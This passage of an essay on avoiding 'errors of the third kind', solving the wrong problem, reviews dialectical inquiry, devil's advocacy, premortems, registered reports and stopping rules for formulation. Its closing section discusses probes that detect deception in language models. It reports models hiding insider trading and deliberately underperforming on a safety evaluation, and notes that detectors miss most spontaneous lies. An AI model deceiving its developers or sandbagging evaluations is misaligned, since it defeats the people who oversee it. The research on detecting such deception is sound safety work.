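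Dunn admits that researchers have seldom tested whether problem-structuring methods work, and that the tests they have done, mostly around 1980, gave equivocal or conflicting results. The only recent progress he mentions is in intelligence analysis, where a 2017 review gathered the evidence on several techniques. He suggests that journal editors don't know the field, and mentions a letter from 45 academics in 11 countries protesting its neglect in America. A more basic reason, he says, is that nobody has agreed on what counts as structuring a problem well. It is therefore odd that the same article describes these methods as likely to "reduce or eliminate" errors of the third kind.

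Kimball's cases suggest a way to test structuring methods. Researchers could give teams of statisticians a client's opening request, such as the one about the two correlations, and an actor who knows the whole experiment and answers whatever the team asks. A random half of the teams would use a structuring method, and the others would have the same amount of time to use as they liked. The researchers would count how many teams listed the right formulation and how many went on to choose it. They would need both counts because Dunn got the speed limit and its rivals from his officials, and went wrong only when he had to weigh them.

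## Arguing against the chosen formulation before work starts

Some officials in Dunn's study argued that the speed limit saved lives, but nobody had the job of pressing their case when Dunn concluded otherwise. Several procedures give someone that job before the work begins. In dialectical inquiry, people read the same data under two opposed sets of assumptions and debate what follows. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a plan without having to offer a rival. In a premortem, a team supposes that its plan has failed and writes down why. Researchers have run experiments on all three, but most started from a problem the experimenter had already formulated.

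### One set of data, two readings

Richard Mason introduced dialectical inquiry to business planning in 1969, and Mitroff spent the next decade developing it with colleagues. *Dialectical Decision Theory* recommended it against errors of the third kind because it uses conflicts over values productively and makes people consider a minimally complete range of problems.

Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, start their case for challenging a formulation before work begins with the historian of science Pierre Duhem's point that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself, because every prediction also depends on background assumptions. If the prediction fails, the researcher learns that the hypothesis or at least one assumption is false, but not which. Kimball's geneticist wanted to know whether neutrons and gamma rays were equally potent,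 but a significant difference could also have arisen because he was wrong to assume that correcting the dose was enough. Mitroff and Bonoma argue that the usual checks on an experiment's validity come too late to catch this, because they apply only after somebody has chosen the subjects, the variables and what will count as data.

Their remedy has five steps:

1. Two parties who disagree write down the assumptions behind their views.
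2. They shape these into pairs of contraries, which are statements that cannot both be true but can both be false.
3. They apply each set of assumptions to the same data. Both parties must consider the data relevant, and the data must allow more than one explanation.
4. Each party works out what its reading implies for policy or for the interpretation of an experiment.
5. Someone committed to neither view hears the debate and decides.

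The outsider matters because the parties may be impossible to persuade. Under the rules of probability, no evidence can change the mind of someone who assigns a view a probability of exactly 100%.

Mitroff and Bonoma illustrate the method with the administrator of a state mental health programme, who must decide whether to abandon, continue or expand community services such as outpatient counselling and visiting social workers. The services divert 10% of expected admissions from hospitals and cost less per patient, because community resources pay for part of the care. But patients treated locally relapse very often, and critics say the care is worse than in state facilities.

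The administrator's preferred assumption is that community services are cheap and effective. A contrary assumption is that they are cheap but ineffective. Under the first, the 10% are patients who no longer need a hospital, so the state should expand the services. Under the second, the relapses suggest that many of the 10% will end up in hospital anyway, so the state should upgrade the services or close them. The exercise has added upgrading to the administrator's original three options, which a calculation of the value of information could not have done.

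It also suggests a better study. Suppose the services keep 100 patients out of hospital this year. If 80 of them are admitted next year, the services mostly delayed admissions, and if only ten are, the services mostly prevented them. The administrator cannot distinguish these cases with the present figures, but could by following the 100 patients for another year.

But both readings assume that the services are cheap. If families, charities and local agencies now pay for care that the state used to fund, the state has saved money without necessarily making care any cheaper. Neither side has a reason to mention this, because a debate tests only the assumptions they disagree on. Mitroff and Bonoma know that two opposing views can both be false, but their procedure includes no step for finding a third.

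Mitroff and Bonoma endorse the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's argument that the facts most damaging to a theory may emerge only when someone looks for them with a rival theory in mind. If so, shared data collected by the programme's supporters may lack what its critics need. Each side should therefore be able to ask for new data as well as reinterpret the existing data.

Finally, the method starts only once people disagree. The engineers in Ackoff's fable all agreed that the elevators were too slow, so they would have had nothing to debate. A team that agrees like this has to appoint someone to build the opposing view.

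### The error as a probability

Mitroff and Featheringham, who defined the error as a probability, also proposed a way to calculate it. They examined how the value of a problem state changes when people represent the problem differently. They then expressed the error as a constrained maximisation, which means finding the largest value a quantity can take within given limits.

For Mitroff and Bonoma, the number is meant to measure how strongly a decision-maker believes that one viewpoint is false, given that he originally believed the other to be true. It has to measure strength of belief because, with contraries, the probability that one view is false if the other is true is always 100%. They say openly that the values behind their "objective" criterion are subjective.

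A simpler calculation shows what such a number can and cannot do. Suppose the mental health administrator lists three formulations and gives each a probability of being the right one:

| Formulation | Probability of being right |
|---|---|
| How can the services reach more patients? | 60% |
| How can they prevent relapses? | 30% |
| Who should pay for them? | 10% |

If she works on the first, her probability of an error of the third kind is 40%. But the three figures add up to 100% only because she has assumed that the right formulation is on the list. If she thinks there is a chance q that it is missing, her probability of error becomes

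1 − 0.6(1 − q).

If q is one half, this is 70%. She cannot work out q from the list. The flattening curve in boundary estimation can suggest that few formulations are missing, but it cannot show whether the right one is among them.

The probability of error also depends on who is judging. A colleague who gives the first formulation only a 20% chance of being right would put the probability of error at 80%, and both people could be reporting their beliefs honestly. We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities by counting how often it rains on days with a 70% forecast. To check these, we would need a large set of projects for which the right formulation later became known, but as Kimball pointed out, most errors of this kind never come to light. Where people have different goals, there may not be one right formulation.

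The exercise is still useful for finding disagreements. Two managers who both say they support the programme may discover that one puts the chance of error at 40% and the other at 80%, and they can then argue about why. Reporting either figure as the programme's error rate would be a mistake.

### Procedures for a team

Mason and Mitroff later turned dialectical inquiry into a procedure for groups of managers, called strategic assumption surfacing and testing. A team running the mental health programme could use it like this:

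1. The organiser divides people into small groups. Members of each group should think alike, and the groups should differ from each other as much as possible. Hospital psychiatrists might form one group and social workers another.
2. Each group chooses a strategy and lists everyone who could affect it or be affected by it. It then writes down what it has to assume about each of them for the strategy to work, such as that families can look after a patient at night.
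3. The group rates each assumption by how important it is to the strategy and how certain the group is that it is true.
4. The groups present their most important assumptions to each other and debate them, paying most attention to those that are important but uncertain.
5. They try to agree on a revised set. Any important assumption that they still dispute becomes a subject for research.

This procedure is especially suitable for choosing a research question because its last step produces a list of things the team does not know but its strategy depends on. The second step also makes people consider those who are absent. If the social workers had to state an assumption about whoever pays for community care, the question of cost might come up even though both groups considered the services cheap.

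Devil's advocacy needs less preparation. *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin and Shapiro, 1982) describes a four-stage version in which planners draw up a plan, present it at a briefing, hear management's criticisms and write a final plan. The critic can attack anything and does not have to suggest an alternative. Mason considered the lack of an alternative a weakness, since a critic who destroys a plan leaves the planners with nothing to replace it. This weakness is especially serious for errors of the third kind. A devil's advocate could have shown the engineers what they already knew, that new elevators would cost more than the rents could justify, without asking whether the tenants were bored.

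The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. After the team has heard the plan, the leader tells them to imagine that it has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the leader revises the plan. Mentioning a weakness doesn't look disloyal, because everyone has been told to explain the failure.

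A team that imagines an ordinary failure will mostly think of ordinary causes, such as a late delivery or a lost grant. To look for an error of the third kind, the leader should ask the team to imagine that the project finished on time and its answer was correct, but the situation is as bad as before. For the mental health programme, the team would imagine that the services met every target for expansion but the hospitals are still full.

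### Forecasting ratios

Schwenk and Thomas (1983), in *Formulating the mess*, note that decision aids typically begin after somebody has recognised and stated the problem. They cite Ackoff, Raiffa and others who warned that this can lead to solving the wrong problem. They discuss dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy as ways to help people recognise and state the problem, but the first experiments on the two methods used a problem that was already fully stated.

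Richard Cosier and his colleagues ran these experiments from the late 1970s. As Chanin and Shapiro describe them, participants predicted companies' price-earnings ratios (share price divided by earnings per share) from three clues: a measure of the company's ability to pay its short-term bills, how quickly it sold its inventory, and its debt relative to its equity. Some received advice as a dialectical debate, some received an expert's advice followed by a devil's advocate's critique, and others received only the expert's advice. Dialectical inquiry did worse than the other two, or at best equally well.

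Cosier's first study of this kind appeared in 1978. Schwenk and Cosier also measured success by the quality of predictions in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (1980). In another 1980 study, Cosier varied goal difficulty and decision context, with three levels of each. He found no significant difference overall between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, though context seemed to matter when people used dialectical inquiry. In an earlier test, *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (1978), Cosier, Ruble and Aplin found that the dialectical method did not in general lead to significantly better objective performance than other planning approaches.

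We can learn very little about errors of the third kind from these results, because the experimenter had chosen both the quantity to predict and the clues to predict it from. A participant could learn to weigh the clues better, but could not discover that the ratio was the wrong thing to forecast or that a fourth clue mattered more. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, found signs that the results could depend on the order in which participants saw the material, which is a weakness even in a test of forecasting.

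### Cases and business games

Charles Schwenk came closer to testing formulation in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984). Participants read about a company and proposed strategies for it. They got an expert's report, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical debate, in writing or on videotape, while a control group got no help. Those who read the devil's advocate's critique proposed more strategic alternatives than those who read the debate or the expert's report alone. Unlike the debate, the critique also weakened the influence of the expert's report on their final recommendations.

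This is evidence that a critic can make people less attached to the first formulation they hear. But people who read the same critique thought of fewer alternatives for individual areas of the business than the control group did. The critique may have shifted their attention to larger questions rather than made them more inventive. We also can't tell from Schwenk's counts whether the extra alternatives addressed the company's real problem.

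David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published the most relevant comparison in 1986. Groups worked on a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, in which members try to reach agreement. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, as one would expect from a method that makes people write down their assumptions. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

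The quality of assumptions was the closest measure these experiments had of whether people had understood the problem. It was an imperfect one, because whoever wrote the case had already selected the facts that mattered, and a group could make excellent assumptions about a company's market while working on the wrong part of its business.

Later studies supported the advantage over consensus. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) tested middle managers on their way up instead of students and again found that the two conflict methods led to better decisions but less acceptance of them. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) offered an explanation in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*. Groups using either conflict method did significantly better than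 the average of their own members, on both recommendations and assumptions, so the methods apparently help a group use what its members know.

Chanin and Shapiro thought laboratory tasks were too artificial to be a fair test of dialectical inquiry, so they used a business game. They divided 200 students into 51 teams, each running a firm that made and sold one product. The teams made 12 quarterly decisions and saw the results of each almost at once. In the dialectical teams, three vice presidents prepared conflicting plans from the same information, then had up to 12 minutes to present them and another 12 to debate them. The whole team then agreed on a set of assumptions and wrote a final plan.

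Teams using dialectical inquiry did best on most measures, averaging a 14.4% return on investment, against 12.2% for teams without a prescribed method. Teams with a devil's advocate made a profit of $808,000, against $438,000 for those without a method. The differences between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy were not consistently significant.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Chanin and Shapiro assigned each method to two whole classes, and the teams in each class apparently competed only with each other. A price war in one class would have lowered the profits of every team in it, whatever method they used, so the experiment had closer to six independent observations than 51. Chanin and Shapiro found a significant difference between only one pair of the six simulated industries. The teams without a method also differed from the rest in being more loosely organised.

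A later experiment with the same game, *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), used business students and experienced managers. Its results favoured dialectical inquiry over devil's advocacy and consensus for long-term planning. Participants also preferred dialectical inquiry, contrary to the earlier findings on satisfaction. No team in either experiment could have made an error of the third kind by the game's own standards, because the rules defined winning.

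### Why the reviews disagree

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 review showed that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies of structured conflict since Mason's. He finds that case studies and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy.

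Fjermestad points out that most experimental groups consisted of students, and that leadership played a clear part in the field studies but not in the experiments. This might suggest that dialectical inquiry needs real managers with real problems, but the field studies are much weaker evidence than the experiments. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin observed that these studies reported positive reactions without showing that the method improved performance. Managers who have spent two days in a debate may well feel that they understand their problem better, but that feeling does not show what they would have decided without the debate.

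Neither group of studies shows which method is better at catching a wrong formulation. The experiments mostly fixed the formulation in advance, and the field studies had nothing to compare their results with. The 1986 finding on assumptions is therefore more useful than the overall tally for someone choosing a research question, and it modestly favors dialectical inquiry. Devil's advocacy suits a team better if it is confident it has the right problem and wants to improve its plan, or if it has only an hour.

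Either method can also do harm. Lyles and Thomas (1988), in *Strategic Problem Formulation*, warn that debate between opposing coalitions is uncomfortable and may leave lasting ill feeling. They also warn that political manoeuvring can end in a standoff that leaves the nature of the problem unresolved. De Dreu and Weingart report that teams decide better when their members disagree before the discussion, but the benefit quickly disappears as conflict intensifies. This is a good reason to hold the debate early, before anyone's budget or reputation depends on one formulation.

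### Critics who mean it

Both methods usually rely on people playing a part. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued that this removes much of the benefit. In an experiment she published with Keith Brown and John Rogers in 2001, groups heard a minority view either from someone who sincerely held it or from an assigned devil's advocate. The advocate's own opinion was either unknown to the group, known to match the assigned position, or known to oppose it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate. In related work, Nemeth found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

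*How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a Spirituality & Health article on this research, reports that sincere dissent leads people to search more widely for information, consider more alternatives and think more originally, even when the dissenter is wrong. It suggests that organisations prefer devil's advocacy because they want these effects without the conflict and dislike that real dissent brings.

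Generating alternatives resembles finding the right problem more closely than forecasting a ratio does, because a team can replace a wrong formulation only if somebody has thought of another. But Nemeth's experiments measured what people thought of, not whether they then chose the right formulation. The practical lesson is to look for someone who really disagrees before assigning someone to argue the other side. The administrator could invite one of the critics who already say that community care is worse. If everyone on a team sincerely agrees, Schwenk's review suggests that an assigned critic is still better than none.

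### What a premortem changes

Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic and randomly assigned them to one of five conditions. Some did a premortem, some listed the plan's pros and cons, some listed only its cons, some wrote a general critique, and the rest were given no technique. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than any of the alternatives did.

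Lowering confidence helps if people were overconfident, as planners often are. But a premortem that lowered confidence equally in good and bad plans would not help anyone tell them apart. Researchers could test this better by giving some people a sound plan and others a plan with a known flaw, such as one that protects hospitals against the wrong strain of flu, and checking whether the premortem lowered confidence more in the flawed plan. Counting how many people named the flaw would bring the experiment closer to measuring errors of the third kind.

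Klein also writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They studied the explanations people gave for events, not whether those explanations later proved correct. They also found that people's explanations changed because they were told the event was certain, not because they imagined it in the past. The study supports asking a team to treat failure as a fact, but the 30% figure does not show that a premortem finds the true reasons for failure, let alone the right problem to solve.

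### Reviewing the question before the data

All these procedures depend on a team's willingness to invite criticism of its own plan. Registered reports, which a few journals introduced in 2013, instead make outside criticism a condition of publication. Researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, and reviewers can reject the study or ask for changes. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan.

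Review of a registered report is better timed than ordinary peer review because it happens before the work starts. In ordinary review, a reviewer who notices a wrong question can only recommend rejecting finished work. If Kimball's geneticist had submitted a registered report, a reviewer would have read that he intended to correct the neutron doses and could have asked how, before he exposed any organisms.

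In *Initial Evidence of Research Quality of Registered Reports Compared with the Standard Publishing Model* (2021), Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to assess 29 registered reports in psychology and neuroscience and 57 similar papers published in the usual way. The registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, by an average of 0.46 points on a scale from −4 to +4. The table gives some of the differences, with 95% credible intervals.

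| Criterion | Advantage of registered reports |
|---|---|
| Rigour of methods | 0.99 (0.62 to 1.35) |
| Rigour of analysis | 0.97 (0.60 to 1.34) |
| Overall quality | 0.66 (0.30 to 1.02) |
| Creativity | 0.22 (−0.14 to 0.58) |
| Novelty | 0.13 (−0.24 to 0.49) |

The researchers who wrote registered reports had chosen the format, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Even if the format caused all of the improvement, the largest gains were in how well people carried out and analysed their studies, and a rigorous study can still answer the wrong question. The ratings for novelty and creativity at least give no sign that registration makes research duller, which some scientists had feared.

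Reviewers are also likely to share the authors' formulation, because editors choose them for knowing the same field. A specialist in the personal risk factors for homelessness might improve every detail of a study of addiction in City B without asking why the study covers only one city. To reduce this risk, a journal could add a reviewer who would have to act on the answer, such as the city's mayor, and send that person the planned tables filled in with dummy results.

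## How long to spend on formulation

Every check described so far takes time that a team could spend on the work itself. Many software engineers would consider that time well spent, because they believe a mistake in a problem statement becomes far more expensive to correct as the work goes on. Some design and planning theorists, however, doubt that anyone can state a hard problem properly before starting to solve it.

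### The cost of a late correction

Software developers traditionally write requirements, which state what a program has to do, before they design, code and test it. A fault in the requirements can cause an error of the third kind, in which the program meets the requirements exactly but doesn't do what its users need. In a 1981 book, the software engineer Barry Boehm estimated that if fixing such a fault costs 1 unit while developers are still writing the requirements, it costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, cites a later estimate by Boehm and Philip Papaccio of 50 to 200 times for faults that reach users. According to McConnell, the cost rises because changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

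Boehm later qualified the claim in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001), which says that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, but that the ratio is closer to 5 for small, noncritical systems. It adds that good design can lower the ratio even for large systems by confining most changes to small, separate parts of the program.

The evidence behind these ratios is thin. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work, and that the original data were no longer available. A 2004 report on NASA projects supported the claim with a table of nine entries. Only the entry from Boehm's book rested on real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

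Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Half the projects lasted about two months or less, and a typical team had six people. Developers logged their time in minutes and recorded the phase in which each fault arose and the phase in which they removed it. The table shows how long they took to remove faults in the requirements.

| Where developers removed the fault | Median time | Time within which they fixed 90% |
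|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Design inspection | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Unit test (one part of the program) | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Integration test (parts combined) | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| System test (whole program) | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

None of the differences in the median column is statistically significant. The only significant increase in the study was for faults made during planning, which took 8 minutes to fix at the requirements review and 24 in unit tests. A moderate effect is still possible, since the slowest tenth of requirements faults took about three times as long to fix at the system test as at the first review. But at Boehm's ratio of 50, a fault that took 13 minutes to fix at review would have taken almost 11 hours in testing, and an increase that large would have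 been hard to miss.

All 171 teams used the same management method, which requires developers to review their work at every stage. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes the method. The data also stop at delivery, so they cannot be used to test the figures for programs already in use.

The definition of a fault is a more serious limit here. Developers logged a change if it was needed to make the product correct. If a team built exactly what the client had asked for and the client then found no use for it, the log might contain no faults. Neither Boehm's ratios nor the 171 projects show what it costs to discover that the whole project had the wrong aim.

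How much work a late correction takes depends on how much of the earlier work can be reused for the new question. In all four of Kimball's consultations, the client already had the data that the right analysis needed, so a late correction took little more than a new calculation. But if a researcher spends two years interviewing households in City B and then learns that the mayor wanted to know why the city's rate is high, the researcher has to start again with other cities.

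### Finding the problem by working on it

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) argued that problems acquire structure as people work on them, and that this is true even of chess. Every position has a best move in principle, but nobody can calculate far enough to be sure of it. A player therefore chooses a move by rough evaluation, sees the reply and thinks again, so they redefine the problem repeatedly during a game.

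Simon's architect starts with little more than a budget and the size of the family. Designing the heating system brings up requirements nobody had mentioned, such as the indoor temperature and the coldest weather to expect. For a while the architect has a well-structured problem, and then moves on to the next one. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships in the early twentieth century. The Sea Lords named the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted, and naval constructors sketched several ships with their likely costs. Specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and signals then joined one after another, until about 14 departments were involved. It was not clear which requirements conflicted until the drawings were nearly complete.

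Simon thought that listing every requirement at the start would not have avoided this, because a person or a computer can use only a little information at a time. Most of what an architect knows is irrelevant at any given moment, and the work prompts the architect to recall the relevant parts. Simon, who had artificial intelligence in mind, denied that ill-structured problems need special methods. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, a review of more than 40 years of later research, supports him but adds that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured.

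Simon also described how this way of working can fail. A later decision may undo an earlier one whose purpose everyone has forgotten, so the finished house can violate a requirement it met halfway through. An architect who designs the front before the floor plan will produce a different house from one who does the reverse. People also tend to fit new information into the formulation they already have, so someone who starts early may learn a great deal without questioning the first version of the problem.

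Rittel and Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that nobody can state a wicked problem without some idea of its solution. One of their examples is poverty. If it comes from low wages, the planner has to study the economy, and if it comes from a lack of skills, the planner has to study schools. Each explanation points to a remedy, and the remedy determines what else the planner needs to know. The planner therefore can't gather all the information before thinking about solutions, because without a possible remedy in mind, there is no way to tell which information is relevant.

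Rittel and Webber also argued that wicked problems have no stopping rule. A student who solves an equation knows the work is finished, but a planner can always look for a better understanding of the problem, and stops because time, money or patience has run out.

Rittel and Webber also warned that planners cannot learn by trial and error without consequences, because they cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily remove it. Their argument supports working out possible solutions early, on paper or at a small scale, but not starting construction early. Boehm and Basili similarly advised software developers not to treat every later change as an avoidable mistake, because some requirements emerge only when people try a prototype.

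### Teaching founders to test their theories

The best experimental evidence comes from new businesses. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined four randomised trials covering 759 firms. The first trial, which they published in 2020 as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. Founders in both groups received ten training sessions.

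In each trial, instructors taught both groups the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and a one-page chart of how a business makes money. The control group could use these tools however they liked. Founders in the treatment group learned to write down a theory of their problem, derive predictions from it, test them and revise the theory. One founder in London sold consumer electronics. He theorized that customers know little about technology and only want a specific problem solved. He predicted that advertising solutions would work better than advertising products, and tested this by promoting some memory cards as the answer for particular devices. Those cards sold much better than the ones he advertised in the usual way.

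The table shows the treatment's effect on the share of firms that abandoned their idea and on average revenue, with p-values in brackets.

| Trial | Firms | Abandoned the idea (percentage points) | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (0.647) | +€10,799 (0.125) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (0.044) | +€1,517 (0.136) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (0.084) | +€3,254 (0.027) |
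| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (0.035) | +€12,228 (0.164) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 (0.001) | +€6,999 (0.030) |

During the study, 34% of the firms gave up their idea. Treated founders were more likely to give up, and did so about 2.7 weeks earlier. They were also 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one major change to what they offered or to whom, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. The first trial had suggested that the training led to more such changes overall, but the later trials did not confirm this.

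The effect on abandoning ideas is fairly convincing because it is similar in the three later trials. It is less certain to be a benefit, since nobody knows what the abandoned ideas would have earned. The training might have made founders gloomier about good and bad ideas alike, which is also a worry about premortems. Trained founders had higher average revenue even though more of them gave up, which is some evidence against this. But many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few successes could account for much of the difference.

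Both groups in the trials had the same number of sessions, so the trials did not compare more time on formulation with less. The founders had also already chosen a problem when the trials began. The results support a particular way of using the time, in which people state what they believe about the problem and then test it. Boehm could approve of stating the beliefs first, and Simon of testing them.

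### When to stop looking

Even if nothing in a wicked problem marks the point at which to stop, the cost of looking further can. Let p be the chance that another week of looking will turn up a better formulation, L the loss the team would avoid by switching to it, and c the cost of the week. On average, the week saves pL, so it is worth spending if

pL > c.

This applies the value of information to the choice of a problem. Suppose that the present formulation, if wrong, would waste the whole project. Measured in weeks of the team's work, c is then 1 and L is the length of the project. For a two-week project, another week of formulation is worthwhile only if the chance of finding something better is above 50%. For a two-year project of about 100 working weeks, a chance above 1% is enough.

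The chance usually falls as the search goes on, because people find the obvious alternatives first. The table uses an assumed chance that starts at 20% and halves after each unsuccessful week.

| Week of looking | Chance of a better formulation | Average saving, two-week project | Average saving, two-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.4 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Second | 10% | 0.2 weeks | 10 weeks |
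| Third | 5% | 0.1 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 0.05 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Fifth | 1.25% | 0.025 weeks | 1.25 weeks |
| Sixth | 0.6% | 0.01 weeks | 0.6 weeks |

The two-year team should spend up to five weeks looking for a better question, and the two-week team less than one. An hour is still worthwhile for the two-week team. If an hour's conversation with the client has a 5% chance of revealing a better question, it saves an average of 4 of the project's 80 working hours. Kimball's statistician disliked long telephone calls but would have benefited from a longer one.

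A cheap pilot changes the sum by reducing L. Suppose the first four weeks of the two-year project serve as a pilot that exposes a wrong formulation 80% of the time. A team with the wrong formulation then loses four weeks if the pilot exposes it and 100 if it does not, an average of

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 100 = 23.2 weeks.

With L at 23.2 instead of 100, the third week of looking saves 1.16 weeks and the fourth saves only 0.58, so the team should start after three weeks instead of five. If the pilot adds four weeks of work whatever happens, it is still worthwhile when the chance of a wrong formulation is above 5%, because it saves an average of 80 weeks if the formulation is wrong.

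However, the pilot has to be able to expose the mistake. Kimball's geneticist could have run a small trial of his neutron experiment and seen a good straight line without discovering the mistake. In a better pilot, the researcher gets a rough answer quickly and asks the person who needs it whether it would settle anything. In Ackoff's fable, the manager could have hung a mirror in one lobby for a week and counted the complaints.

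All of these inputs are guesses, and p is the hardest to estimate because a team sure of its formulation will put it close to zero. An estimate from someone outside the team is safer. Long projects don't need a precise figure, since the first week of checking is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. L can also be much larger than the time wasted. If a regulator acts on the answer to the wrong question, patients may be harmed, so a month of checking could be worthwhile even for a two-week analysis.

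Under the rule, the team considers only the next week, which works when the chance falls steadily. If the team spends the first two weeks arranging interviews and the third holding them, it should judge the three weeks together. Otherwise it would give up before speaking to anyone.

### Signs of stopping too early or too late

A team has probably stopped formulating the problem too early if its question already contains a solution, as "How can we make the elevators faster?" does. Another sign is that its members write different questions when each is asked to write down the question separately. If the team later keeps reversing decisions or changing direction, that suggests nobody settled what the work was for, though a single change of direction after a good test may only mean that the test worked.

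The search has probably gone on long enough once Dunn's curve of new formulations has flattened. It has gone on too long if all the remaining formulations call for the same first month of work, because the team can do that work and choose afterwards. People also sometimes spend weeks arguing about a question they could settle with a few days of data.

Another warning sign is a problem that keeps getting wider. Raiffa (1982), in *Policy Analysis*, recalls a seminar on where to put New York's firehouses. Someone objected that the real problem was preventing fires, which made it a problem of housing. Others thought it was about the distribution of income and the economic system. Each step was reasonable, but the city still had to decide where to put its firehouses. Raiffa advised analysts to choose a manageable piece of the problem and revise its boundaries as they worked. He also thought it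 could be worth waiting to learn more before making an irreversible commitment.

But stalling risks the error in Raiffa's old joke, solving the right problem too late. In the rule above, the harm from another week rises sharply if it would delay the answer past the date of the decision. If a legislature votes in June, a study that reports in July cannot affect the vote, however well chosen its question. The researchers should subtract the time the study needs from the time left before the vote, and spend no more than the remainder deciding what to ask.

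## Testing an alignment research question before working on it

Alignment research aims to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. A system that deceives its developers can hide its other failures from them, so several groups have asked whether a probe can detect when a language model is deceiving someone. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The checks described so far reveal several problems with this question.

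### A lie detector for language models

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known design in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how to build it:

1. The researcher takes a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and enters it as the model's reply.
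2. The model processes this reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. The researcher records the activations at one layer of the model for every token (a word or part of a word) except the last five. Without its ending, the statement is neither clearly true nor clearly false, so the probe can't simply learn to recognise false statements.
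4. The researcher uses logistic regression to find the weighted sum of activations that best predicts which instruction the model received. The average of this sum over a new answer is the answer's score.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested the probe on a model that concealed insider trading and on one that deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

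Anyone using the probe also has to choose a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After the discrepancy was corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

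### The number a release decision needs

Suppose a developer wants to use a probe to help decide whether to release a model. A bad statement of the research aim would be:

> To find out whether a probe can detect deception.

A better one would be:

The goal is to measure the share of deceptive answers that the probe misses when its threshold is set to flag 1% of honest answers to similar questions. The deceptive answers must be ones that the model being considered for release gave without being instructed to lie.

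Researchers more often measure the miss rate on lies they told the model to tell, because they can produce thousands of them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used a test set that included 2,928 deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B, 122 of which the model gave without being told to deceive. The paper's detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at its usual threshold it flagged only 2% of the spontaneous lies. For a smaller Llama model, it flagged 9%.

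The overall AUROC for the larger model was 0.98, which gives no hint of this failure. A detector that ranked every instructed lie above every truthful answer and merely guessed about the others would score

(2,806 × 1 + 122 × 0.5) / 2,928 = 0.98.

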